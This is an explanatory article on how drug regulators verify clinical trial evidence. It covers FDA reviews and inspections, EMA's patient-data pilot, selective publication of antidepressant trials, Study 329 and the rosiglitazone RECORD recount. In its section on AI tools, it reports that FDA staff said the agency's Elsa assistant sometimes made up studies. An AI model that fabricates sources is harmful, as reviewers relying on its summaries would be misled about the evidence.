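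Reviewers check some parts of an application more closely than others. Siegel said they paid more attention to primary endpoints and to trials without blinding. Equivalence trials, which are meant to show that a new drug is equivalent to an old one, also needed more care. Careless work tends to hide a drug's effect, which hurts the sponsor in an ordinary trial but can help it in an equivalence trial. If patients in both groups skip their pills and nurses mix up the records, the two groups will look more alike.

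These analyses raise questions that only the sponsor can answer, so reviewers send it information requests throughout the review. They might ask why the woman's follow-up ended on day 91, or request a table that the application lacks. Sponsors send new material as amendments to the application. The HHS Office of Inspector General found an average of 38 amendments for each of the 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the drug centre approved in fiscal year 2001, though some amendments concerned the label. The replies are the sponsor's account, but reviewers can check many of them against the data.

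### Visiting the hospitals

To find events that never reached the sponsor's database, inspectors have to go to the hospitals.

David Lepay, who ran the drug centre's inspection division, described the process in the same 1999 volume. The FDA tries to pick the sites that contribute most to the drug's apparent effect or its statistical significance, often because they enrolled the most patients. Reviewers help choose the sites and the records that inspectors examine most closely. They also compare hospitals, so inspectors might visit a site with oddly uniform results.

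Suppose one hospital enrolled 120 of the heart tablet trial's 2,000 patients, 60 in each group, and reported three events on the tablet and 14 on placebo. Without that hospital's patients, the trial has 97 events among 940 tablet patients and 116 among 940 placebo patients, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to about 0.17. An inspector should go there because the trial's success depends on that hospital's records, even though the hospital may have done nothing wrong.

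Once there, the inspector can ask for the charts and check whether each patient existed, met the entry criteria and signed a consent form. The inspector can also compare dates and diagnoses with the submitted data, look for unreported side effects, and count the leftover pills. In 1997 the FDA inspected 302 American investigators and found no violations at 40% of the sites, problems the investigator could correct at 56%, and major violations at 3%. The most common violations were failures to follow the protocol (25%), problems with patient consent (21%) and inadequate source records (20%).

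In one of the worst cases, inspectors found ineligible patients at a site, blinding that someone had broken halfway through the study, and treatment records dated before the person concerned had worked there.

When inspectors find serious problems, the FDA asks whether they cast doubt on the whole study or only on one site. Murray Lumpkin, a deputy director of the drug centre, said that if only one site is in doubt, the agency asks whether the study still holds up without that site's data. The heart tablet trial would not hold up if the data from its suspect site were removed.

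The weakness is that inspectors visit few sites. The FDA inspected 180 American sites for 37 of the drugs with new active ingredients that it approved in 1997, between two and 13 per application and about five on average. Many applications had scores of sites. If inspectors chose five of 80 hospitals at random and one of the 80 had invented patients, they would have a 6% chance of picking it. If four hospitals had invented patients, the inspectors would still miss all four about 77% of the time.

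Choosing influential hospitals to inspect makes it more likely that inspectors will find the problems that matter most to the result. But as Lepay pointed out, the findings don't show how common violations are at the hospitals nobody visited. Small errors spread over 60 hospitals could also affect a trial without making any one hospital stand out.

Sponsors send their own monitors to the sites, who should catch much of what inspectors miss, but Lepay's review of six investigators who had committed serious misconduct gives reason to doubt that they do. Adequate monitoring should have detected most of the violations, yet no sponsor reported any of the six to the FDA, even though one had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. According to Stan Woollen, Lepay's deputy, the sponsors had left out these investigators' data without ending their work at the sites, and the regulations did not require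 a report.

Even a thorough inspection misses some problems. If a doctor writes a false diagnosis in the chart and copies it onto the form, the two will match. If the woman from the example has her heart attack while visiting her sister in another city, the trial hospital's chart may not mention it.

### Written reviews and the decision

Each specialist writes a separate review. A doctor assesses benefits and harms in patients, a statistician assesses the strength of the evidence, and a pharmacologist may assess cancer risks from animal studies. They also pass questions to one another. If the doctor's reanalysis gives a different result from the sponsor's, the doctor is likely to ask the statistician to check it, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*

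Under the 2005 template, statisticians were to say how strongly the data supported the company's claims but not whether the FDA should approve the drug. Approval also depends on other factors, so the FDA might approve a drug with weak results if it treats a fatal disease that has no other treatment, or reject one with strong results if it damages the liver. Keeping the two questions separate makes it harder for someone who wants a drug approved to overstate the evidence for it.

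The director of the review division, or of the office above it, reads the reviews and decides whether to approve the application. The director can consult an advisory committee first, although managers told the inspector general that they had little time for these meetings. The number of meetings the drug centre held on new drug applications fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, partly because companies were submitting fewer applications. The FDA then sends an approval or a complete response letter. After an approval, it publishes many of its reviews, which researchers have compared with the journal articles on the same trials.

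### Time, staff and AI tools

Siegel said in 1999 that clinical and statistical reviewers frequently spent at least half their time on an application assessing whether the data were valid, in a broad sense. Standardised files have probably made some of this work faster since then.

Inspections are an additional expense. Inspecting an American site took an average of 70 hours and cost an average of $7,350, including preparation and the report. At five sites per application, that comes to about 350 hours and $37,000 in 1990s prices.

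Reviewers were already complaining about a lack of time in the inspector general's 2003 report. In its survey, 58% of respondents said six months was inadequate for a priority review, and 25% said ten months was inadequate for a standard review. Among respondents with at least five years at the agency, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth scientific review. Only about 47% of the reviewers responded, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to respond. But 78% of respondents were confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work, and reviewers said in interviews that they did not believe they were ignoring key information to meet deadlines.

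The FDA's *Net Hiring Data* show that the drug centre had 6,044 employees at the start of fiscal year 2025 and 4,888 on 31 December 2025, a drop of 19%. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, 746 people left and six joined. These figures cover all staff, so they don't show how many of those who left were reviewers.

The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the agency had hired only 350 of a planned 3,200 scientific reviewers and investigators by May (Pallone, 2026). In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies. GAO estimates that it can take two to three years to fully train new food and drug inspectors.

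So far the staffing losses have not stopped the reviews. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group, concluded that the system had held together, but with far less margin for error. But a review that meets its deadline isn't necessarily as thorough as before. A reviewer with less time could still reproduce the heart tablet's p-value of 0.035 in an afternoon. Rereading the chest pain files takes much longer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if reviewers skipped it.

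The FDA hopes that AI tools will save some of this time. In June 2025 it introduced Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for reading, writing and summarising. The agency said staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and identify priority sites for inspection. The following month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes made up studies. A reviewer who relied on its summaries would again be reading a second-hand account of the evidence, and would have to check it against the records.

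### The European approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has traditionally relied much more on the applicant's own analyses. Its committee's clinical assessment was "mainly based on" summaries and study reports, according to a pilot plan from EMA (2022). Some applicants do send data on individual patients, but as listings in PDF files, which EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* describes as hindering analysis. A European assessor could find the woman's heart attack in such a listing but couldn't easily recalculate the result with and without the 30-day rule.

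European regulators could already request the underlying data. In September 2022 they began a pilot to find out what they would gain from having it at the start. Companies volunteered structured patient data with their applications, and either national agencies' assessors or an EMA contractor analysed it.

EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* gives the first results, which cover five applications up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for assessment and decisions, and 93% saw value in using the data to choose sites for inspection. Participants reported that assessors could answer some questions from the data instead of asking the company. They saw the greatest benefit for complex applications and for drugs whose benefit-risk balance was disputed. The SDTM and ADaM formats were adequate for the work,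 but the agencies had limited knowledge of them and needed more statisticians and programmers.

This is weak evidence that reanalysis leads to better decisions. It consists mostly of the opinions of people who took part. The companies also chose whether to submit their data, so a company with something to hide could stay out. A stronger test would be to give the same application to two teams, one with the patient data and one without, and compare their conclusions.

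The pilot had taken in 13 applications by December 2025, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) calls it successful. The EU's rewritten medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and most of it will apply from December 2028, as Infosalus' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports.

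Under the European Commission's original proposal, companies would routinely submit patient data with a first application. A negotiating text from the Council of the EU (2024) instead let national authorities require supporting raw data "where appropriate". Assessors who have to ask for the data need a reason to be suspicious, and the sponsor's summary may not provide one. The law also shortens the scientific assessment of new medicines from 210 days to 180, so European assessors may have to learn to reanalyse trials under a tighter deadline.

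## Antidepressant trials: journal articles compared with FDA reviews

The FDA's published reviews let readers check journal articles against the agency's account of the same trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants. In the journal articles, 94% of the published trials appeared successful. The FDA had judged 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be successful.

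### The FDA's list of trials

Researchers need a list of trials from outside the journals to find out what the journals left out. The FDA has one because a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of an application. The agency therefore knows about each of these trials and its primary endpoint before anyone knows the result. After the trial, the company must report the results from the planned methods, and FDA statisticians check them against the raw data.

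Turner had worked as a medical reviewer at the FDA. The research team found the reviews of the four newest drugs on the agency's website. For the other eight, they used paper copies that colleagues had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 randomised, double-blind trials with a total of 12,564 adult patients. Each trial compared one of the drugs with placebo as a short-term treatment for depression.

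The team sorted the trials by the FDA's verdict. A trial was positive if the drug did significantly better than placebo on the primary endpoint. They called a trial questionable if it showed no significant benefit on that endpoint but had significant results on several others, or if even an established antidepressant in the same trial failed to beat placebo.

They then searched databases and reference lists for an article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the company, and as a last step sent it a certified letter with a deadline. Few articles named a primary endpoint, so the team used the first drug-placebo comparison in the results section, since most readers would take that comparison for the main result.

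### How 51% became 94%

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials raises the share to 73%, or 37 of 51. Journal articles also presented as positive 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, so a reader would count 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. Articles reported a disappointing result for only three of the 36 trials that had one.

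By this calculation, the missing trials add 21 percentage points and the 11 conflicting articles add 22, but the split depends on the order of the steps. If the 11 articles are counted first, they raise the share from 51% to 66%, and the missing trials add the other 28 points.

Counting successful trials doesn't show how much the drugs helped, so Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between the drug and placebo groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If depression scores had a standard deviation of eight points, the drugs' advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 points in the journals.

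More than half of this increase came from leaving out the unpublished trials. In the FDA's data, the unpublished trials had an average effect of 0.15 and the published ones 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and differences between the articles and the FDA's reviews of the same trials raised it further, to 0.41.

The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, so it also distorted comparisons between drugs. In the journals, mirtazapine had a larger effect than venlafaxine (0.57 against 0.51), but in the FDA's data it had a smaller one (0.35 against 0.40). Gaps this small may be due to chance, but a doctor who had only the articles would have favoured mirtazapine without good reason.

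### Missing trials, changed outcomes and favourable wording

Anyone with the FDA's list can count the unpublished trials, but Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Publication rates also varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published in a journal, compared with only a third of the bupropion trials.

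A changed outcome is harder to notice because the article exists and its numbers may all be correct. Suppose the heart tablet trial ends with 102 events against 130 and a p-value of 0.051, so it fails on its primary endpoint, but the tablet patients spent significantly fewer days in hospital. An article could open with the hospital days, leave out the primary endpoint and still contain no false number. Similarly, all 11 conflicting antidepressant articles highlighted a positive result as if it were the primary one. Nine of them omitted the planned primary result, and two gave it less prominence than the better results.

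Favourable wording often accompanies a changed analysis, and Turner and colleagues did not measure it separately. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), their follow-up on newer drugs, has a good example. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each missed their primary endpoint. The published article combined them and changed how the analysis handled patients who dropped out. Under the planned method, a patient who left in week three kept the week-three score to the end. The article instead used a statistical model based on the scores from all of a patient's visits.

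With the new method, the combined result was statistically significant, and the authors highlighted it in the abstract. The separate results of the two trials began on the fifth page of the results section. Combining the trials would not have produced a significant result without the new method. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results from the planned analysis, the effect size was only 0.10 (p = 0.27).

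Many statisticians prefer the newer method of handling dropouts, so using it was defensible. But a doctor who read only the abstract would not have learned that both trials had failed by the standard chosen in advance.

### Is the FDA's verdict a fair yardstick?

These comparisons treat the FDA's verdict as correct, but that verdict is a judgement based mainly on an endpoint fixed in advance, which may not be the best measure of whether patients got better. A trial of a useful drug can also fail because it was too small or because patients on placebo happened to do well.

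Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that the planned methods are necessarily better than the alternatives, and they point out that one failed trial does not show that a drug is useless. When they combined all the trials of each drug, including the unpublished ones, each of the 12 drugs did better than placebo, though by less than the journal articles had suggested.

Relying on a planned endpoint limits the role of chance. If a company tests a useless drug and measures eight unrelated outcomes, the drug will do significantly better than placebo on the primary endpoint in 2.5% of such trials, but on at least one of the eight outcomes in about 18%. Depression scales overlap, so the real figure would be lower than 18%. Even so, choosing the main outcome after seeing the results will produce more false successes than naming it in advance.

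The main finding also holds if the FDA was too strict. Without the 12 questionable trials, 38 of 62 trials (61%) were positive according to the FDA, compared with 42 of 45 (93%) in the journals. Even if the journals were right about all 11 disputed trials, only 49 of the 74 trials (66%) would be positive. The articles would still give too favourable a picture because many of the other trials were never published.

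### Newer antidepressants and trial registration

The 2022 follow-up covers 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results, six were not published, and two were the desvenlafaxine trials in the combined article.

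Journals had therefore openly reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts four of 37 unsuccessful older trials as openly reported, while the 2008 article counts three of 36.) If the two desvenlafaxine trials count as apparent successes, a journal reader would see 17 successes in 24 trials, or 71%, while the FDA's figure was 50%. That 21-point gap is still sizeable, but it is about half as large as the gap for the older drugs.

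The inflation of effect sizes also fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. Because the drugs' measured effects were smaller, the relative inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%. Turner and colleagues found no inflation when they counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. However, the agency chooses which doses to approve by how well they did in the trials, so this calculation leaves out many of the poor results that companies might not publish.

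All eight of the poorly reported trials tested desvenlafaxine or vilazodone. Five of the seven vilazodone trials went unpublished, so a doctor looking for evidence on that drug would have found two articles, both positive. For the two drugs approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journal articles matched the FDA reviews on every trial.

Trial registration may explain part of the improvement. The FDA approved the 12 older drugs before the journals' 2005 rule and the 2007 US law, which made registration compulsory for many trials. If a company registers a trial and publishes nothing, anyone can see that the trial went unpublished. The follow-up's list of trials fits this explanation. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one did not.

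This is far from proof, because the trials without a registry number may be older, from a time when companies also faced less scrutiny. Both trials in the combined desvenlafaxine article had registry numbers, so registration didn't prevent that article. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement anyway. They also had data on only four drugs and 15 unsuccessful trials.

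The rules have been weakly enforced. By the time of the follow-up, the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results, and many journals still accepted trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. The FDA does sometimes act. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* describes letters sent to two companies for failing to report results.

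Turner and colleagues suggest going further with a format called Registered Reports, in which, before a study starts, a journal reviews its plan and makes a preliminary decision about whether to publish the results. More than 300 journals offered this format by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### Study 329

The studies by Turner and colleagues examined only whether the drugs worked. Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents, also led to a long dispute about harm. The drug's maker, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial. According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 took paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or placebo for eight weeks.

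The trial's results appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, in an article that described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). Academic psychiatrists were listed first among its authors, but according to Gizmodo, court documents show that GSK had hired a communications agency to write the first draft. The agency's writer and the lead author contradicted each other about this under oath.

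FDA documents show that the company itself had reported Study 329 to the agency as negative, and that the agency agreed. The FDA criticised the study in 2002, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It never approved paroxetine for adolescents, and it later warned about the drug's risks for depressed children and teenagers. Yet the journal article remained in the medical literature with its favourable conclusion.

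In 2015, the medical journal *The BMJ* published a reanalysis by independent researchers, who worked through tens of thousands of pages of original trial documents. Doshi, an editor at the journal, reports that they concluded paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for adolescents with depression. The reanalysis was part of Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, an initiative that encourages researchers to publish or correct trials that others have abandoned or misreported.

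Individual records are especially important for judging harm, because someone has to choose a term for each side effect before counting it. Critics of the 2001 article say it hid suicidal behaviour under the term "emotional lability". A reader of the table can't tell from that term what happened to the patient, but someone with the patient's records can find out and choose a clearer one.

The reanalysis also involved judgement, and the researchers knew about the controversy before they started. Their conclusion that the drug didn't work is more convincing because the FDA had judged the trial negative more than a decade earlier, based on the company's own submission.

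GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal did not act until 2025, when it attached an expression of concern to the article after a critic sued the publisher. This notice warns readers that an article may be unreliable but does not withdraw it. A judge later dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

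### What the FDA makes public

Comparing the antidepressant articles with the FDA's verdicts was possible only because the agency's reviews became public. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the FDA posts an "action package" online when it approves a new drug. The package includes the reviews and other documents from the assessment. It used to contain a separate review from each discipline, so outsiders could see whether the statistician and the doctor agreed.

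In June 2019, the FDA announced that it had begun to combine its reviewers' separate reviews into a single document. Public Citizen asked for the individual reviewers' writing behind one such document, for the cancer drug Balversa, and sued when the agency did not reply. The FDA then told the group that it had no such records. If reviewers disagree while they write a combined review, outsiders may never find out.

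The FDA published much less about drugs it rejected. It usually treated its complete response letters as confidential business information, so companies could decide what to tell investors and patients. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In 2010, FDA advisers had proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not adopt the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, later said the main obstacle in his time was the staff needed to remove confidential details.

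In July 2025 the FDA changed its policy and released more than 200 complete response letters (CRLs) for drugs it had since approved, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing Complete Response Letters for drugs and biologics* explains. *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that in September the agency added 89 letters about products it had not approved and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them.

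In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop releasing drug rejection letters. It argued that the policy was unlawful, and it wanted companies to have advance notice and ten days to object before a letter came out, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. The FDA paused the releases that month. On 10 July it posted 14 more letters and said others would follow, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters as controversial policy resumes*. The agency also proposed a rule that would give its commissioner formal power to publish the letters. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases appeared to have stopped again.

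Even when the FDA publishes the letters, they are a poor substitute for full reviews because they contain the agency's objections, often with long passages blacked out, but not the analyses behind them. Researchers could use the letters to check a company's press release, but would struggle to repeat the antidepressant comparison for rejected drugs. Without the letters, the public would again depend largely on the company to explain why the FDA rejected its drug.

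## Rosiglitazone: a reviewer's recount and an independent second one

The FDA and the outside researchers who reanalysed Study 329 agreed that the drug it tested had not worked, but the FDA's own staff disagreed about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2010, an FDA reviewer read patient records from a large trial of rosiglitazone and concluded that the trial could not provide reliable evidence of safety. Three years later, a university group finished its own recount of the trial and got almost the same result as the company.

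### The alarm over heart attacks

GSK, which had also paid for Study 329, sold rosiglitazone as Avandia for type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999. European regulators first rejected the drug, then approved it in 2000 and asked for a long-term trial of its effects on the heart. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006, according to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

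In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier trials. A few weeks later, Kazi (2007) reported in *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* that their analysis of 42 trials had found the odds of a heart attack to be 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as on the comparison treatments (interval 1.03 to 1.98). For deaths from diseases of the heart and blood vessels, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval (0.98 to 2.74) included 1.

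Nissen and Wolski had only the totals for each trial. Many of the trials were short, and the heart attack counts had not been adjudicated. The lower confidence limit was 1.03, so a few changes to those counts could have made the result non-significant. But another meta-analysis that year, of four trials with 14,291 participants, found a similar increase in heart attacks (42%), according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. In July, an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher risk, and the agency added a boxed warning to the label that year.

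GSK's main reply was RECORD, the trial the European regulators had requested. Some of its 4,447 patients took rosiglitazone with either metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older diabetes medicines, and the rest took both older medicines together. The trial was open-label, meaning patients and their doctors knew who was taking what. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient took judged the deaths and hospital stays that the doctors reported.

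The company published interim results in 2007 and final ones in 2009. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, meant to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the older drugs. The primary endpoint was a hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes. The trial measured the result as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups. For the trial to succeed, the upper end of the ratio's interval had to stay below 1.20. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports a ratio of 0.99 (interval 0.85 to 1.16) after an average of five and a half years, so the trial met that standard.

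The result for heart attacks was much less clear. In the rosiglitazone group, 64 patients had a heart attack, compared with 56 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. This is compatible with no increase, but also with the 43% increase in the meta-analysis. RECORD did confirm another harm, heart failure, which was about twice as common on rosiglitazone.

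### Marciniak reads the case report forms

In July 2010, the FDA asked 33 outside experts whether to take rosiglitazone off the market. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in the agency's cardiovascular division, had reviewed 549 case report forms from 56 sites in the RECORD trial, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. If each form belonged to a different patient, he covered about one in eight of the trial's patients.

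According to Medical Xpress (2010), Marciniak wrote in his review that he had found errors and that half of them were "substantial". He also said he would have rejected RECORD's design as "inappropriate and biased" if anyone had consulted him in advance. GSK had presented RECORD as reassuring, but Marciniak thought it suggested that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart attacks.

How much such errors matter depends on how they are split between the two groups. If the trial had missed ten heart attacks in each group, the true count would be 74 against 66, and the comparison would hardly change. But if it had missed 15, all in the rosiglitazone group, the difference would become statistically significant, and that is only about one missed heart attack for every 150 patients who took the drug.

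Part of the dispute was about which events should count. GSK said it was a "misconception" that it had removed silent heart attacks, which cause no obvious symptoms, from the data. It said they had never been an endpoint. Silent heart attacks still damage the heart, so a reviewer assessing a drug's safety might reasonably count them even if the protocol doesn't.

FDA staff were divided as well. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010), a trade-press article, attributed this partly to different ideas of reviewers' role in analysing data. Karen Mahoney, another FDA doctor, said RECORD was the only new randomised trial of the drug's cardiovascular effects since 2007, but that it couldn't resolve every safety question.

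Twelve of the 33 experts voted to withdraw the drug, according to Citeline's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. The FDA kept it on the market but restricted it to people for whom other medicines had failed, and required doctors to submit a form for each patient and patients to acknowledge the risks (Healio, 2013). European regulators suspended sales. The FDA also required GSK to commission a recount of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD.

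### The recount at Duke

GSK paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university group, to do the recount. (The institute also re-adjudicated a trial of the drug avacopan in 2026.) The company, the FDA and RECORD's steering committee commented on the protocol before the recount began. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Members of the steering committee helped to write it, including one who had chaired the committee that first judged the events.

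The Duke team began by looking for events the first committee had never seen. Staff ran a computer program over the trial's database to flag possible heart attacks and strokes, whether or not the patient had gone to hospital. They also read the case report forms by hand, including the doctors' free-text notes. Lopes (2013), which describes the methods, lists a search blinded to treatment among the objectives. The team found 314 deaths, 2,101 suspected heart attacks and 496 suspected strokes. Removing duplicates and false leads left 2,210 cases.

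RECORD was open-label, so a patient's file could show which drug they took. Duke's staff removed this information before the doctors read the files. Two doctors judged each case independently, and a committee of at least three settled any disagreement. They applied RECORD's original definitions and then a newer set from the FDA, which did not require a hospital stay for an event to count as a heart attack or stroke.

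The team had much less success obtaining new records. Many research groups at the trial sites had disbanded, the team could not get some ethics approvals, and rules in some countries blocked access to patient files. The extra work added 328 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one patient followed for one year), about 1% of the 25,833 total. Follow-up for the combined endpoint of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was still incomplete for about one patient in six. The Duke doctors thought they had enough information to judge 94% of the strokes and 78% of the heart attacks, but only 46% of the deaths.

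The table compares the two counts under the original definitions. A hazard ratio above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Patients, first count (rosiglitazone v comparison) | Hazard ratio, first count | Patients, Duke's count (rosiglitazone v comparison) | Hazard ratio, Duke's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
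| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The hazard ratios barely changed. Duke counted 11 heart attacks that the first committee had not, five on rosiglitazone and six in the comparison group. It left out three that the first committee had counted, one on rosiglitazone and two in the comparison group. With the FDA's newer definitions, the hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.15.

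Cardiovascular deaths changed the most, rising from 131 to 184 even though Duke counted only six more deaths overall. Suppose a man with cancer died at home, months after his last visit. The first committee would usually have attributed his death to something other than heart disease. Duke's doctors would have called the cause unknown, and both analysis plans counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. This added similar numbers of cardiovascular deaths to both treatment groups, so the comparison between them changed little.

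### The FDA relaxes its restrictions

Duke's results went to an FDA advisory committee in June 2013. According to NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013), most of the agency's reviewers supported them, and Marciniak was the exception. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports that Preston Dunnmon, a reviewer in the same division, called the recount "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive" and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results. His conclusions did not take the open-label design into account.

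Thirteen committee members voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to leave them alone and one to withdraw the drug. The data on deaths had persuaded the committee that the FDA could relax its controls, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013). Death is the hardest outcome to misjudge, because doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, even if they disagree about the cause.

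The FDA replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers. In an internal poll, the reviewers who took part in the meeting favoured ending the programme, but the agency's managers chose the more cautious option. The FDA later dropped the programme as unnecessary. By then, few American doctors still prescribed rosiglitazone.

The case also changed the rules for other diabetes drugs. From 2008, the FDA's guidance asked companies to show before approval that a new drug was unlikely to raise the risk of major cardiovascular events by 80% or more. If an increase of 30% to 80% was still possible, the agency could require another trial after approval.

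### What the second recount could not repair

Duke's recount is good evidence that nobody had biased the handling of the events in GSK's database. If the company's contractor had tended to leave out heart attacks in patients on rosiglitazone, a search of the whole database should have found more omissions in that group than in the other, and it didn't. The advisers in 2010 had also worried that RECORD had too few events. Mahaffey and colleagues found a heart attack rate of 0.54 per 100 person-years, which they considered consistent with other trials in similar patients.

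Nissen was not convinced. "Duke could only adjudicate what was provided to them by GSK," he told a journalist (NEJM, 2013). He pointed out that GSK faced lawsuits over the drug, which gave it a strong reason to supply files that favoured it. Mahaffey and colleagues say that GSK gave them access to all the trial data, but acknowledge that they don't know how many events the trial sites never reported.

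The open-label design is a more serious problem because it could distort the records without any dishonesty. Suppose two patients, one on rosiglitazone and one on the older drugs, have the same mild chest pain. A doctor who has read about the 2007 meta-analysis might order a blood test for the first patient and send the second home. Another doctor, who trusts rosiglitazone, might do the opposite. If a doctor never orders the test, the file has no result, and a blinded committee can't know that a heart attack went unrecorded.

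Mahaffey and colleagues checked for this by counting only events up to the publication of RECORD's interim results in June 2007, about two weeks after the meta-analysis. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.11, close to the 1.15 for the whole trial under the same definitions, so the publicity doesn't seem to have changed the result much. This check wouldn't reveal a bias present from the start.

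The trial recorded too few heart attacks to show whether rosiglitazone changed the risk, and perfect records would not have fixed that. Duke's confidence interval allowed for anything from 20% fewer heart attacks to 59% more. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner* reports that the recount reassured the committee members about the trial's findings but left them uncertain about the drug's risks. Mahaffey and colleagues say that only a large double-blind trial could give a definitive answer. One such trial, TIDE, had been under way, but the FDA had put it on hold.

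### The shared patient data

In 2013, GSK launched a website where outside researchers could apply for patient-level data from its trials. Wallach and colleagues used it to obtain data from 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients, and from RECORD. They analysed RECORD separately because it included observational follow-up.

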